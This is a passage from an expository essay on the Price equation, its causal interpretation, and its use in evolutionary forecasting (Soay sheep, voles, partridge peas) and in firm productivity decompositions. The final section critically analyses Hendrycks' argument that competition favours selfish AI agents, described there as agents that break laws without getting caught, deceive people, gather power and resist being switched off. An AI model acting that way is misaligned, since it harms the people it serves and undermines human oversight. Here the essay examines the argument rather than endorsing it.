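Frank offers a simpler route to causal interpretation, starting from the product rule, which the Price equation shares with the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition of wage gaps. If average income in a group equals b times the average of some predictor x, plus a constant that is the same for both groups, then the difference between two groups is

Δz̄ = bΔx̄ + x̄′Δb

Here b is the first group's slope and x̄′ is the second group's average. Suppose the first group averages 14 years of schooling and earns $3,000 more for each year, while the second averages 12 years and earns $2,500 more for each year. The second group earns $12,000 less on average. The difference in schooling accounts for $3,000 × 2 = $6,000 of this, and the difference in pay per year of schooling accounts for 12 × $500 = $6,000. If the groups switch roles, the two parts are $5,000 and $7,000.

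Economists often care most about the part due to pay, because it may reflect discrimination. The geneticist Ronald Fisher emphasized the other part in 1930, when he used the same algebra to study the change in a population's mean fitness. He treated the part due to changing gene frequencies as the effect of natural selection, and the part due to changes in the genes' effects on fitness as a change of context. Price and others found this division strange, since selection itself can alter the context. Frank defends it as a comparison in which the genes' average effects stay fixed, much as a physicist can study gravity separately from friction.

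According to Frank, such a split becomes causal when we interpret the regression coefficients as effects and choose a what-if comparison that specifies what stays fixed. In the wage example, the $3,000 must be what another year of schooling would add to someone's income. If people with more schooling also tend to have richer parents who help them find good jobs, the coefficient is too high, and the $6,000 is not what the second group would gain from two more years at school. The part due to pay might also reflect unmeasured differences in experience.

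Frank (2026), in *Fisher's fundamental theorem and regression in causal analysis*, therefore says that the economists' decomposition can "in proper situations" be used for causal analysis. Zhang (2026), in *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, describes how economists try to meet this condition when they study whole wage distributions. To estimate what wages would be under a higher minimum wage, they reweight the data to make groups comparable, rather than simply looking at wages in places that already have one. They also state the assumptions under which the result would be causal.

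Frank presents his derivation as a simpler way to reach results that other researchers obtained with increasingly elaborate formal methods, including Okasha and Otsuka's. His algebra is simpler, but the product rule gives −0.10 whether customers avoid disclosure or care only about speed. The more elaborate methods are meant to distinguish such cases.

### From an effect to a change in the population

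Once someone has supplied a causal model, the covariance converts effects on individual members into a change in the population. Return to the 200 assistants, let f be 1 for a fast assistant and 0 for a slow one, and suppose that fitness is a constant plus b times z plus c times f. If disclosure and speed do not affect each other, b and c are their separate effects. The selection term is then

Cov(w, z) = b Var(z) + c Cov(f, z) = 0.25b − 0.125c

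Many combinations of effects give the same −0.10. In every row of the table, the disclosing assistants have an average fitness of 0.8 and the concealing ones 1.2.

| Effect of disclosure, b | Effect of speed, c | Selection term | Selection term if disclosure and speed were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.10 | 0 |
| +0.2 | 1.2 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

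In the last row, customers reward disclosure, but disclosing assistants lose market share because so many of them are slow. If companies made them as fast as the others, disclosure would spread. The selection term can also be zero even when disclosure has an effect. With b = 0.2 and c = 0.4, the benefit of disclosure exactly offsets the disadvantage of being slow.

Okasha and Otsuka reject the suggestion that the covariance is at least good evidence of a cause, since researchers seldom have a complete list of the possible explanations. They recommend treating the covariance as an estimate of a quantity in a model chosen beforehand. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* follows this order, first setting out models of how traits affect one another and fitness, and then using the Price equation to calculate how the average trait would change under each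 model.

Sober makes a related distinction between *source laws*, which describe the circumstances that produce selection, and *consequence laws*, which describe what selection does to a population. The Price equation is a consequence law. One of Sober's examples of a source law comes from Fisher's work on the sex ratio. If animals mate at random, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and males are in the majority, then selection favors producing daughters. A biologist can use this law to predict which strategy will be fitter before counting any grandchildren. A source law for shopping assistants would have to state when customers reward disclosure, which may depend on whether they usually discover a defect before or after paying.

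## How well do forecasts built on the decomposition do?

Animal breeders know what causes reproduction in their flocks because they choose which animals breed. If a breeder keeps only the heaviest sheep, weight determines which ones have lambs. The breeder's equation usually forecasts the result fairly accurately in these conditions, according to *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait* (Hunter, Ashraf and colleagues, 2022).

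Wild populations are much harder to forecast. Biologists have measured many traits that are heritable and go along with reproductive success, yet don't change as the equation implies they should. They call this the *stasis paradox*, and body size is the standard example. Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues (2017) report in *Bigger Is Fitter?* that selection almost always appears to favour heavier animals, and that the heritability of body mass averages 0.33 across 151 estimates. Animals should therefore be getting bigger quickly. The body size of species does tend to increase over geological time, but at a tiny fraction of the expected rate.

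### Two forecasting rules

The breeder's equation multiplies the selection term by the trait's heritability, which is correct only if the trait itself accounts for its association with fitness. The *Robertson–Price identity*, also called the secondary theorem of selection, does not need this assumption. The breeder's equation was derived from this identity, which is Δz̄ = Cov(w, g), where w is fitness relative to the mean and g is the part of a trait that an individual passes on through its genes (its *breeding value*).

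Suppose well-fed animals are heavier and have more young, but weight makes no difference to how many young an animal has. Cov(w, z) is positive, so if weight is heritable, the breeder's equation forecasts heavier offspring. But the well-fed animals got more food by luck and have no more genes for heaviness than the others. Cov(w, g) is therefore zero, and the offspring will be no heavier than their parents' generation.

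Biologists can't observe g directly, so they estimate it from pedigrees with a statistical method called the *animal model*, which uses the known fractions of genes that relatives share. If the relatives of heavy sheep tend to have many lambs, even relatives born in other years and to other mothers, then genes for weight are probably associated with genes for fitness.

To forecast the trait from the identity, biologists must still assume that offspring inherit g without systematic change and that the environment affects them as it affected their parents. They must also count each parent's lifetime offspring. By the time they have that count, most of the next generation has been born, so the result is closer to a measurement of genetic change than to a forecast.

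### Soay sheep

Biologists have followed individual Soay sheep on the Scottish island of Hirta since 1985. Larger sheep survive better and have more lambs, and size is heritable, but the sheep have been getting smaller. Morrissey, Parker and colleagues (2012) applied both rules to the population in *The Prediction of Adaptive Evolution*, measuring fitness as the number of lambs each of 2,114 sheep had in its lifetime. For weight, the selection term was 7.52 kg and the heritability about 0.076, so the breeder's equation gave a predicted increase of 0.57 kg per generation. The table shows the forecasts for all four traits, with standard errors.

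| Trait | Breeder's equation | Robertson–Price identity |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | +0.57 ± 0.25 kg | −0.01 ± 0.41 kg |
| Hind leg length | +1.58 ± 0.53 mm | −1.09 ± 1.28 mm |
| Horn length (males) | +12.2 ± 5.3 mm | +12.6 ± 9.1 mm |
| Scrotal circumference | +1.6 ± 1.3 mm | +4.9 ± 4.1 mm |

The two rules give similar predictions for horns but different ones for body size. Because the errors are large, Morrissey and colleagues also directly tested the assumption behind the breeder's equation. If weight itself leads to more lambs, an extra kilogram should add the same number of lambs whether it comes from a sheep's genes or from a good start in life. For weight and leg length, the genetic part of the trait added less than the non-genetic part. The evidence was strong for leg length (p = 0.0006) and borderline for weight (p = 0.048). They found no sign of a difference for horns.

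This result has two possible explanations. Something unmeasured, such as good grazing, may make some sheep both larger and more fertile. Or being larger may itself help sheep reproduce, while the genes for size have other effects that reduce fitness. The identity comes out the same in both cases, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

A common remedy is to include more traits, using a version of the breeder's equation that allows for genetic correlations between them. With all four traits included, the equation still forecast larger sheep, and its forecast for horns fell from 12.2 mm to 5.5 mm, further from the identity's figure. Morrissey and colleagues suspect that the error for legs also affected the horn forecast, because the two traits are genetically correlated. Measuring more variables can therefore make a forecast worse if the important one is still missing.

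Hunter and colleagues later estimated the sheep's breeding values from DNA markers as well as from the pedigree. Adult weight fell by an average of 0.067 kg a year over the study, but between 1990 and 2015 the breeding values rose by about 0.011 kg a year. Chance could explain the rise, though the researchers consider selection more likely. The sheep were evolving to be slightly heavier while their environment made them lighter, perhaps because small sheep that would once have died were surviving the milder winters.

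The breeder's equation therefore predicted the right direction of genetic change but greatly overestimated its size. Even if a generation lasted five years, the forecast would be 0.11 kg a year, ten times the measured rate. The Robertson–Price estimate was closer, but its uncertainty was so large that it was consistent with anything from a loss of 0.8 kg per generation to a gain of 0.8 kg.

Janeiro, Henshaw and colleagues (2025), in *An early-life survival and reproductive trade-off shapes selection on body size*, looked for a hidden disadvantage of large size in female lambs. Heavier lambs are more likely to become pregnant in their first year. A lamb of average weight had a 50% chance of surviving the year if she was not pregnant and a 24% chance if she was. Early pregnancy greatly reduced lifetime fitness when the study area was crowded, with 671 sheep, but made almost no difference when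 there were 321.

Even so, the total effect of weight on fitness was positive at low, average and high densities, so this cost cannot by itself explain the missing growth. But the causal graph used in the calculation has no variable for how well each lamb was fed, so a hidden cause could still be inflating the apparent benefit of weight.

### Voles and birds

The two rules differ even more for a population of snow voles in the Swiss Alps. Bonnet and colleagues found from ten years of records that heavier voles survived better and had more young, and that body mass had a heritability of 0.21. The breeder's equation forecast an increase of 0.17 g a year in animals that weigh about 42 g as adults. Mean mass changed by 0.08 g a year, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The Robertson–Price identity gave a genetic decrease of 0.29 g a year.

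Good conditions, such as plentiful food, apparently made voles both heavier and more successful, while genes for heaviness reduced the survival of juveniles over winter. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that young voles that would be small as adults finish growing before the snow arrives, while those that would be larger are still growing when winter begins. They describe this as partly speculative. Adding body and tail length to the forecast hardly changed it.

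The size of the genetic decrease is less certain than its direction. A separate estimate, based on the trend in breeding values, was a decrease of only 0.07 g a year, and its margin of error just included zero. That method tends to be biased towards the observed trend in body mass, which was flat or slightly upward, so it may understate the decrease.

Hidden causes also affect forecasts of when birds breed. Birds that lay early usually raise more chicks, and laying date is heritable, so the breeder's equation forecasts earlier laying, but this often does not happen. As *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* explains, a favourable environment puts some birds in good condition, and those birds both lay earlier and raise more chicks. Laying earlier would not by itself give a bird more chicks.

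In other cases the environment changes the trait directly. *Climate warming and Bergmann's rule through time* describes populations of great tits and red-billed gulls whose body size fell while their breeding values did not change. Selection showed no sign of favouring smaller birds in either population, and may have favoured larger great tits. A worsening environment probably caused the decline, and its effect would appear in the transmission term.

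### Genetic variance in fitness

A forecaster can also estimate how fast a population is adapting overall by using fitness itself as the trait, instead of a trait such as weight. The covariance in the Robertson–Price identity then becomes the genetic variance in relative fitness. By Fisher's fundamental theorem, this variance is the proportion by which selection alone raises mean fitness in one generation, so a value of 0.10 means an increase of 10%.

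*Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals* (Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues, 2022) estimated this variance in 19 populations of wild birds and mammals, using records of almost 250,000 individuals. The estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.497, with a median of 0.10 and a mean of 0.185, about twice the mean of earlier estimates. There was clear evidence that the variance was above zero in roughly half of the populations.

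These figures limit how fast any trait can respond to selection, because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For a trait with a heritability of 0.3, the standard deviation of g is √0.3, or 0.55, of the trait's own standard deviation. The standard deviation of genetic fitness is √0.185, or 0.43. The trait's mean can therefore change by at most 0.55 × 0.43 = 0.24 standard deviations per generation. Only about a tenth of measured changes in wild populations exceed 0.03. The limit allows rapid evolution, but we cannot tell from it which traits will change or in which direction.

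The variance doesn't predict the size of a population either. If mean fitness rose by 10% every generation, it would be 2.6 times its original level after ten generations, and the population would grow explosively. None of the 19 populations did, so mutation, immigration or a deteriorating environment must have cancelled the gains. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that 11 of the populations would recover from a one-third loss of fitness in fewer than ten generations if nothing opposed selection and the variance stayed constant. They call this a thought experiment and say that their results cannot show whether the populations will persist.

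Even long records may be too short to estimate the genetic variance in lifetime fitness precisely in a single population. In *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022) analysed 28 years of data on about 6,000 common terns. Their estimates of this variance were effectively zero but very uncertain, so the terns may still have been adapting.

### Partridge peas in six pairs of years

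*Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* (Shaw, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) used the Price equation to compare forecast and actual changes in fitness in the partridge pea, an annual plant of the American prairies. The researchers crossed plants from three populations in a greenhouse and sowed seeds from the same families near each population's home site in three successive years. They planted the offspring of the previous year's plants beside the second and third sowings. This let them compare offspring with the parents' families in the same year, and so separate genetic change from the effect of a better or worse year.

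They measured fitness as the number of seeds produced per seed planted. The table gives the changes in mean fitness from parents to offspring, calculated from their estimates and rounded.

| Site and years | Selection | Environment | Residual | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conard, Iowa, 2015–16 | +0.15 | +2.85 | −2.61 | +0.39 |
| Conard, Iowa, 2016–17 | +0.48 | −2.57 | −1.15 | −3.24 |
| Grey Cloud Dunes, Minnesota, 2015–16 | +0.17 | −1.10 | +0.99 | +0.06 |
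| Grey Cloud Dunes, Minnesota, 2016–17 | +0.13 | +3.49 | −1.85 | +1.76 |
| McCarthy Lake, Minnesota, 2015–16 | +0.40 | −1.32 | +0.27 | −0.64 |
| McCarthy Lake, Minnesota, 2016–17 | +0.35 | −0.56 | −0.26 | −0.47 |

Selection raised mean fitness in all six cases, although the first increase was not statistically clear, and the gains were smaller than the fundamental theorem had predicted. The environment had a larger effect than selection in every case, and the residual did in four. The residual arose partly because families that did well in one year often did badly in the next. In the Price equation, the effects of the environment and the residual together make up the transmission term.

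A forecast based on selection alone would have put the Iowa plants at 4.12 seeds per seed planted in 2017, but they produced 0.41. Adaptation still appears to have softened the effect of a bad year at McCarthy Lake, even though mean fitness fell. In 2016, a worse year than 2015, the offspring there produced 2.08 seeds per seed planted, while the parents' families produced 1.40 when sown again.

### Understanding and prediction

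Even if the Price equation alone cannot forecast, it may help scientists understand past changes. Seven researchers debated this in *What is the price of using the Price equation in ecology?* (Bourrat, Godsoe and colleagues, 2023). In that paper, the philosopher Pierrick Bourrat argues that science needs both understanding and prediction, and that critics fault the equation for failing at a task it cannot perform.

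Much of the dispute concerns a related formula that Michel Loreau and Andy Hector introduced in 2001. Ecologists use it to study why a mixture of plant species often yields more than its members do on average when grown alone. In an invented example, grass A yields 10 tonnes alone and grass B yields 6. Sown half and half, they should yield 5 + 3 = 8 tonnes, but they yield 7 + 2.4 = 9.4. The formula divides the extra 1.4 tonnes into a *selection effect* of 0.6, because the more productive grass did better than expected at the other's expense, and a *complementarity effect* of 0.8, which ecologists often attribute to species using different resources.

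The ecologists Pradeep Pillai and Tarik Gouhier object that the expected yield may be wrong. Plants often grow larger when they have more room, so grass A might also have yielded 7 tonnes if sown alone at half density. In that case grass B had no effect on grass A, and the formula would count a benefit of spacing as a benefit of the mixture, even though the parts would still add up to 1.4.

William Godsoe, who defends the approach, points out that the change in a population's size is also just one number minus another, and nobody calls it meaningless. This is a fair reply to the charge that bookkeeping has no use, but it does not answer Pillai and Gouhier, who object to giving the parts names that suggest causes. Van Veelen similarly says that a way of dividing up change cannot be tautological, general and meaningful all at once.

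The journal's editors conclude that users of such formulas should compare the parts with a *null model*, that is, what each part would be if a proposed cause were absent. A plot of grass A alone at half density would provide one, as sowing the parents' families again did for the partridge peas. Bourrat is right that understanding and prediction are different aims, but both require a claim about what would have happened otherwise.

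### What a forecaster could have checked

These failures all came from the assumptions and estimates that biologists used to turn an identity into a forecast, not from the Price equation or the Robertson–Price identity. In many cases there were warning signs.

Hidden causes were the easiest problem to foresee. In 2010, Morrissey, Kruuk and Wilson warned in *The danger of applying the breeder's equation in observational studies* that the equation relies on strong assumptions about what causes differences in fitness. Comparing genetic and non-genetic effects, as was done for the Soay sheep, tests those assumptions using only data on the parents, so a forecaster can do it before seeing how the offspring turn out. Failing the test is a good reason to distrust the forecast, but passing it is weaker evidence in the forecast's favour, particularly when the sample is small.

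A changing environment is harder to allow for, because data from a single generation cannot show how the next environment will differ. Records from several years at least show how much the effects vary. *A New Twist on an Animal Model Reveals Environmental Constraints on Selection* (Gross 2006) describes a 20-year study of birth weight in Soay sheep. In harsh years, selection for heavier lambs was strong but there was little genetic variation in weight, while in good years selection was weaker and genetic variation was greater.

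Averaging across years hides this pattern. Suppose that in half of all years the selection term is 0.2 kg and heritability is zero, while in the other half the selection term is zero and heritability is 0.3. Multiplying the average selection term, 0.1 kg, by the average heritability, 0.15, gives a forecast of 0.015 kg per generation, although no year produces any response.

Readers should be able to see how imprecise a forecast is, if the forecaster reports it. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) note that, until recently, the usual methods did not fully capture the uncertainty in estimates of selection and genetic variation. Some predicted changes are also too small to test easily. *Micro-evolutionary response of spring migration timing in a wild seabird* gives a forecast from the breeder's equation that common terns will arrive 0.74 days earlier in spring over 27 years, with a margin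 of error from 0.43 to 1.30 days. A few warm springs could easily hide a change of that size.

A company could adapt the sheep test to its shopping assistants. If disclosing defects causes customers to leave, the effect should be the same whether an assistant discloses because of its original design or a later update. If assistants designed to disclose lose customers but assistants that start disclosing after an update do not, something else about the original designs, such as their speed, is probably responsible. But if the slow assistants are also the ones updated, both comparisons will show the same misleading loss, and the company will need to assign the updates at random.

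## What does the decomposition show about competition between firms?

In 1953 Milton Friedman made a forecast about firms that resembles the breeder's forecast about sheep. He argued that economists can assume firms maximise their profits, even though few managers do the necessary calculations, because competition selects the firms that behave as if their managers had done them. Those firms prosper and attract resources, while the others lose resources and eventually close. The economist Armen Alchian had made a more cautious argument in 1950. He held that a firm survives if it makes some profit and does better than its actual competitors, even if it doesn't make the most profit possible. It may manage this through luck, trial and error, or copying successful firms.

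The economist Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that an argument like Friedman's needs to specify the process by which selection works. For selection to work, profitable firms have to spend their profits on expanding and keep doing what made them profitable long enough for the expansion to matter. Selection can't favour a practice that no firm has adopted. And a rule of thumb that gives ideal results at today's prices may give bad ones when prices change, so a firm's present success doesn't show that it would behave like a maximiser in general.

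Economists have since tested parts of this story with records on individual firms and factories. They usually measure productivity rather than profit maximisation, and they break down productivity growth using nearly the same algebra as the Price equation.

### The Price equation for an industry

Let z be a firm's productivity, such as its output per hour of work, and let q be its share of the industry's workers or output. The industry's productivity is the weighted average z̄, and a firm's fitness is the factor by which its share grows. The most common formula, from Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan's *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), splits the change in z̄ into five parts. Primes mark values at the end of the period.

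| Part | Formula | Place in the Price equation |
|---|---|---|
| Between | Σ Δq(z − z̄), over surviving firms | Selection term |
| Exit | −Σ q(z − z̄), over firms that close | Selection term |
| Within | Σ qΔz, over surviving firms | Transmission term |
| Cross | Σ ΔqΔz, over surviving firms | Transmission term |
| Entry | Σ q′(z′ − z̄), over new firms | None |

Exit counts as selection because a firm that closes has a fitness of zero. If no firms open or close, the between, cross and within parts are the three quantities that Okasha and Otsuka used to ask what would have happened without selection. *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth* (Holm, 2014) describes the formula as a slight generalisation of Price's equation. The formula is arithmetic, like the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition of wage gaps, and needs no assumption about causes.

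Stan Metcalfe, Thorbjørn Knudsen and Esben Sloth Andersen brought the Price equation itself into evolutionary economics. In *Population Thinking, Price’s Equation and the Analysis of Economic Evolution* (2004), Andersen calls the equation's two terms the selection effect and the innovation effect. "Innovation effect" is too narrow a name, because productivity inside a firm can fall, or can rise for reasons other than new ideas.

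### Two firms, and then a third

Suppose firms A and B each employ half of an industry's workers. Firm A produces $120 of output per hour worked and firm B produces $80, so the industry average is $100. Five years later, A has 60% of the workers and produces $140 per hour, while B has 40% and still produces $80. The average has risen by $16, to $116.

The between part is 0.1 × 20 + (−0.1) × (−20) = $4, because workers moved from the less productive firm to the more productive one. The within part is 0.5 × 20 = $10. The cross part is 0.1 × 20 = $2, because the firm that improved also grew. In the Price equation, the selection term is the between part, $4, and the transmission term is the sum of the within and cross parts, $12.

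Foster and colleagues also use a second formula, adapted from one that Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev applied to Israeli firms in 1995. It has no cross part, because it weights each change by the average of the starting and final values. Firm A's average share is 55%, so the within part is 0.55 × 20 = $11. The between part is 0.1 × 130 − 0.1 × 80 = $5. This formula splits the cross part equally between the other two, so selection accounts for 31% of the growth instead of 25%.

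The cross part can also be negative. If A had stayed at $120 while B shed workers and improved to $100, the average would have risen by $12. The Foster formula would divide this into $10 within, $4 between and −$2 cross, and the Griliches–Regev formula would divide it into $9 within and $3 between. In this case, averaging lowers selection's share of the growth from 33% to 25%.

Suppose instead that B closes and a new firm, C, opens. At the end, A has 70% of the workers and produces $140 per hour, and C has 30% and produces $110. The average has risen by $31.

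| | Foster formula | Griliches–Regev formula |
|---|---|---|
| Within | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Between | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Cross | 4.0 | None |
| Exit of B | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| Entry of C | 3.0 | −1.7 |

Firm C has no predecessor, so the Price equation needs the extra term for newcomers that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith introduced in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change* (2009). In Frank's simplified version, that term is 0.3 × (110 − 100) = $3, the same as the entry part of the Foster formula. The other 70% of the final population comes from A, and the ordinary equation's selection and transmission terms are each $14 after being multiplied by 0.7.

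C's entry has opposite signs in the two columns because the Foster formula compares C with the industry's starting average of $100, while the Griliches–Regev formula compares it with $115.50, the midpoint between the starting and final averages. Neither benchmark is wrong, but the choice between them changes what it means to say that the new firm helped.

An analyst must also decide whether to count C as a new firm. If C bought B's factory and kept its staff, the analyst could treat C as B's successor. The selection term would then be $8 and the transmission term $23, with no entry or exit. Mergers raise the same difficulty, and some researchers leave out firms that have merged.

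### The same factories under two formulas

In real data, whether selection looks important can depend on the formula used. Foster and colleagues applied both formulas to American manufacturing plants. They measured both *multifactor productivity* (output relative to a combination of labour, capital and materials) and labour productivity (output per hour). The table gives each part as a percentage of growth for two of their calculations. Net entry combines the entry and exit parts.

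| | Within | Between | Cross | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor, 1977–87, Foster | 48 | −8 | 34 | 26 |
| Multifactor, 1977–87, Griliches–Regev | 65 | 10 | None | 25 |
| Labour, 1977–82, Foster | 122 | 85 | −127 | 20 |
| Labour, 1977–82, Griliches–Regev | 59 | 21 | None | 20 |

Holm lists the 85% in the third row as one of the few findings of strong selection in such studies. The other formula gives a between part of only 21% for the same plants and years. The difference comes from the cross part, which is very large and negative because the plants whose output per hour rose most were also losing share of hours worked.

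In 1980, for example, the average American steelworker worked at a plant with 7,000 workers, and by 1985 at one with 4,000. Many plants reorganised and became more productive as they shrank. If a plant raised its productivity by cutting staff, then its loss of share and its gain in productivity were the same event, and there is no good reason to assign that event to selection, to change inside the plant, or half to each.

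Reporting errors can also produce a cross part. If a plant reports too many hours in the first year, its productivity looks too low and its share of hours too high. When it later reports correctly, it seems to have improved and shrunk. If shares are based on output, a plant that reports too little output in the first year later seems to have improved and grown. Averaging the two years reduces both distortions, which is the main argument for the Griliches–Regev formula. But Foster and colleagues doubt that errors explain the whole difference, because the results are similar for output per hour and output per worker, which firms report fairly accurately.

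Their estimate for net entry hardly depends on the formula, but it does depend on the length of the period. Over a single year, new plants account for about 1% of employment and closing plants for 2%, while over ten years the figures are 26% and 28%. New plants as a group also tend to become more productive as they gain experience and the weakest of them close. Studies therefore find that entry and exit contribute little to annual changes but a lot to changes over a whole decade.

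The treatment of entry is also open to challenge. *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit* compares new and closing firms with the surviving firms of the same date. On this comparison, C's entry lowers productivity by 0.3 × 30 = $9, because C is less productive than A. For Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, the method attributes much more productivity growth to shifts in market share among surviving firms than the older formulas do. The estimated bias in the older formulas' figures for entry and exit is up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth.

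### Do productive firms grow faster?

The between part measures selection only indirectly, because it depends on how much firms differ as well as on how strongly the market rewards the better ones. Evolutionary economists often assume that a firm's share grows at a rate proportional to its lead over the average, Δq = βq(z − z̄). Multiplying by z and summing over firms gives βVar(z), the regression form of the selection term. To test selection directly, economists can check whether β is positive and how much of firms' growth is explained by their lead over the average.

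Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues ran such a test in *Corporate performances and market selection*, using firms with at least 20 employees in Italy from 1991 to 2004 and in France from 1989 to 2004. Differences in productivity typically accounted for less than 5% of the variance in sales growth, and in most industries for less than 3%. More productive firms were clearly more profitable, but profitability accounted for only about 5% of the variance in growth, so Winter was right to question whether profitable firms expand.

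Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, extended the test to 36,144 manufacturing firms in four countries between 2000 and 2007 (from 2001 in Germany). They also calculated the between part with a formula like Griliches and Regev's. They left out entry and exit because their data did not identify them reliably. The table shows the result for the median industry in each country.

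| | Between part, as a share of productivity growth | Variance in sales growth that productivity accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| France | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | −1% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 9% | 15% |

Selection was no stronger in Britain and America, which have freer markets, than in France. The figures in the last column are higher than those of Bottazzi and colleagues partly because the earlier method left out lasting differences in productivity between firms.

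Selection can be strong in the long run even when firms' advantages explain little of the variance in their growth. Growth rates among French firms in the same industry have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. Suppose half the firms have an advantage that adds 2 points a year to their growth. This advantage would account for only 0.25% of the variance, yet those firms would double in size relative to the others in about 35 years.

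The regression coefficients are better evidence against strong selection for productivity. In the median industry, a 10% productivity lead over rivals this year goes with growth about 2 percentage points faster, but the same lead last year goes with growth about 2 points slower. A firm with a steady lead therefore grows almost no faster than its rivals, and only a firm that has recently improved grows faster. This contradicts the simple model, in which the size of the lead determines growth.

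Dosi and colleagues suggest that each industry contains several separate markets. Fiat does not compete with Ferrari, so comparing their productivity does little to predict which will grow, but if either firm becomes more productive, it may win customers from its direct rivals. Another explanation is that a surge in orders raises a firm's sales and also keeps its existing workers busier, which raises measured productivity. Dosi and colleagues found that past growth generally does not lead to higher productivity later. Growth could still raise productivity within the same year, however, so even the 14% to 19% may overstate how far productivity drives growth.

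### Signs of stronger selection

Holm argues that the usual methods understate selection when workers are moving between industries. Factories use a lot of machinery, so they have higher output per worker than many services. Suppose that average productivity rises by $5 because workers move to better firms within each industry, but falls by $4 because workers move from factories to services. A formula that pools all firms gives a between part of only $1. Holm separates the two effects by using the Price equation for groups, with industries as the groups. In Danish data for 1992–2010, this made a large difference to the estimate of selection among firms.

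The strength of selection also varies over time. Holm cites a study of Canadian manufacturing which found that selection dominated productivity growth between 1973 and 1979 but contributed almost nothing in the following two decades. Holm's own results tentatively suggest that selection is stronger in recessions, and Foster and colleagues likewise found that shifts between plants contributed more in downturns. An estimate from a boom may therefore be a poor guide to a slump.

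Some recent work suggests that market competition may favor something other than productivity. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* reports that productivity rises with a firm's revenue up to the 90th percentile and then falls sharply among the largest firms. The largest firms stand out for their higher *returns to scale*, meaning that their output rises more when they increase all their inputs together. In Sober's terms, there may be strong selection for the ability to expand, and any selection of productivity may be partly a by-product. A study that measured only productivity would not detect selection for the ability to expand.

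The relationship between productivity and growth may also be curved. *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) uses corporate tax records and finds that firms with middling labour productivity expanded their fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, faster than firms at either extreme. A straight line fitted to such data could have a slope near zero even if productivity mattered a good deal. Dosi and colleagues looked for a curve in their data and found none, but they measured sales growth, and a very productive firm may be able to sell more without buying more machines.

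Stronger selection might slow long-run growth. Kondziella (2026), in *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion*, studies why Swedish firms of the same age became more unequal in size between 1997 and 2017. A model in which productivity gaps between firms widened fits the pattern best. In that model, wider gaps raise productivity by moving resources to better firms, but they slow later growth. This evidence is indirect because the role of selection comes from the model.

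### Copying and redesign

In most of these studies, the largest part of productivity growth took place inside existing firms or plants. It was about 90% or more in the median industry of each country that Dosi and colleagues studied, and 48% or 65% for the American plants over ten years. Part of the gap arises because some studies measure firms and others measure plants. When a firm closes its worst plant and expands its best, the change counts as exit and reallocation in plant data but as improvement within the firm in firm data.

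The within part also combines several kinds of change. A firm may invent a better method, copy one from a rival, buy new machines or hire better managers, and none of the formulas can separate these. The data support the claim that firms change mostly from within, but they don't show how much of that change is imitation.

Imitation can spread a successful practice without changing any firm's share. Suppose that B copies A's methods and raises its output from $80 to $120 per hour, while each firm keeps half the workers. Average productivity rises by $20, all of it in the within-firm part, and the selection term is zero. But an analyst who tracked methods of production instead of firms would count the whole $20 as selection, because A's method had doubled its share of the industry and B's old method had disappeared.

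B may have copied A because it was losing customers or expected to. So competition can have a large effect on how firms behave even when the between part is small. A small between part does count against Friedman's mechanism, in which better firms displace worse ones, at least if this is supposed to happen quickly. Low-productivity plants are more likely to close, but large gaps persist among those that remain. In the British data, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. The evidence fits Alchian's version better, since it requires only that firms beat their actual rivals and allows them to do so by copying.

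## What does the argument that markets will erode AI values take from the equation?

Friedman expected competition to fill an economy with efficient firms. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects it to fill the world with selfish AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision. The paper appeals to the Price equation several times. Its argument comes down to five premises:

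1. AI agents differ from one another.
2. Later agents resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of agent spread faster than others.
4. Selfish agents are among the kinds that spread faster.
5. Human choices do not offset this advantage.

If all five hold, the most influential agents will become more selfish over time. To illustrate the fourth, Hendrycks imagines a careful company that tells its agent not to break the law and a less careful one that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will generally earn more, and other companies will adopt agents like it or fall behind. "Selfish" also covers agents that deceive people, gather power or make themselves hard to switch off.

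The first three premises are the *Lewontin conditions*, which Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970 to describe when natural selection occurs. Hendrycks calls them variation, retention and differential fitness, and writes that each is "formally justified by the Price equation". He also uses the equation to apply Darwinism beyond biology, since it does not mention genes. One of his examples is web browsers. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built Internet Explorer's replacement on the same technology as Chrome.

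### What the equation supplies

There is something to the claim of formal justification. Under the simple causal graph that leads to the breeder's equation, and with mean fitness at 1, the change in the mean is

Δz̄ = β × Var(z) × heritability + δ̄

where δ̄ is the average difference between members and their successors. The three factors in the product correspond to differential fitness, variation and retention. If any of them is zero, selection has no effect on the next population's mean, which is a good reason to care about all three conditions.

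But this doesn't show that AI agents meet the conditions, or whether β is positive or negative for a given trait.

| Premise | What the equation contributes | What has to come from evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents differ | Selection has no effect without variance | How much agents differ in the trait |
| 2. Later agents resemble earlier ones | Resemblance determines how much of selection's effect lasts | How close the resemblance is |
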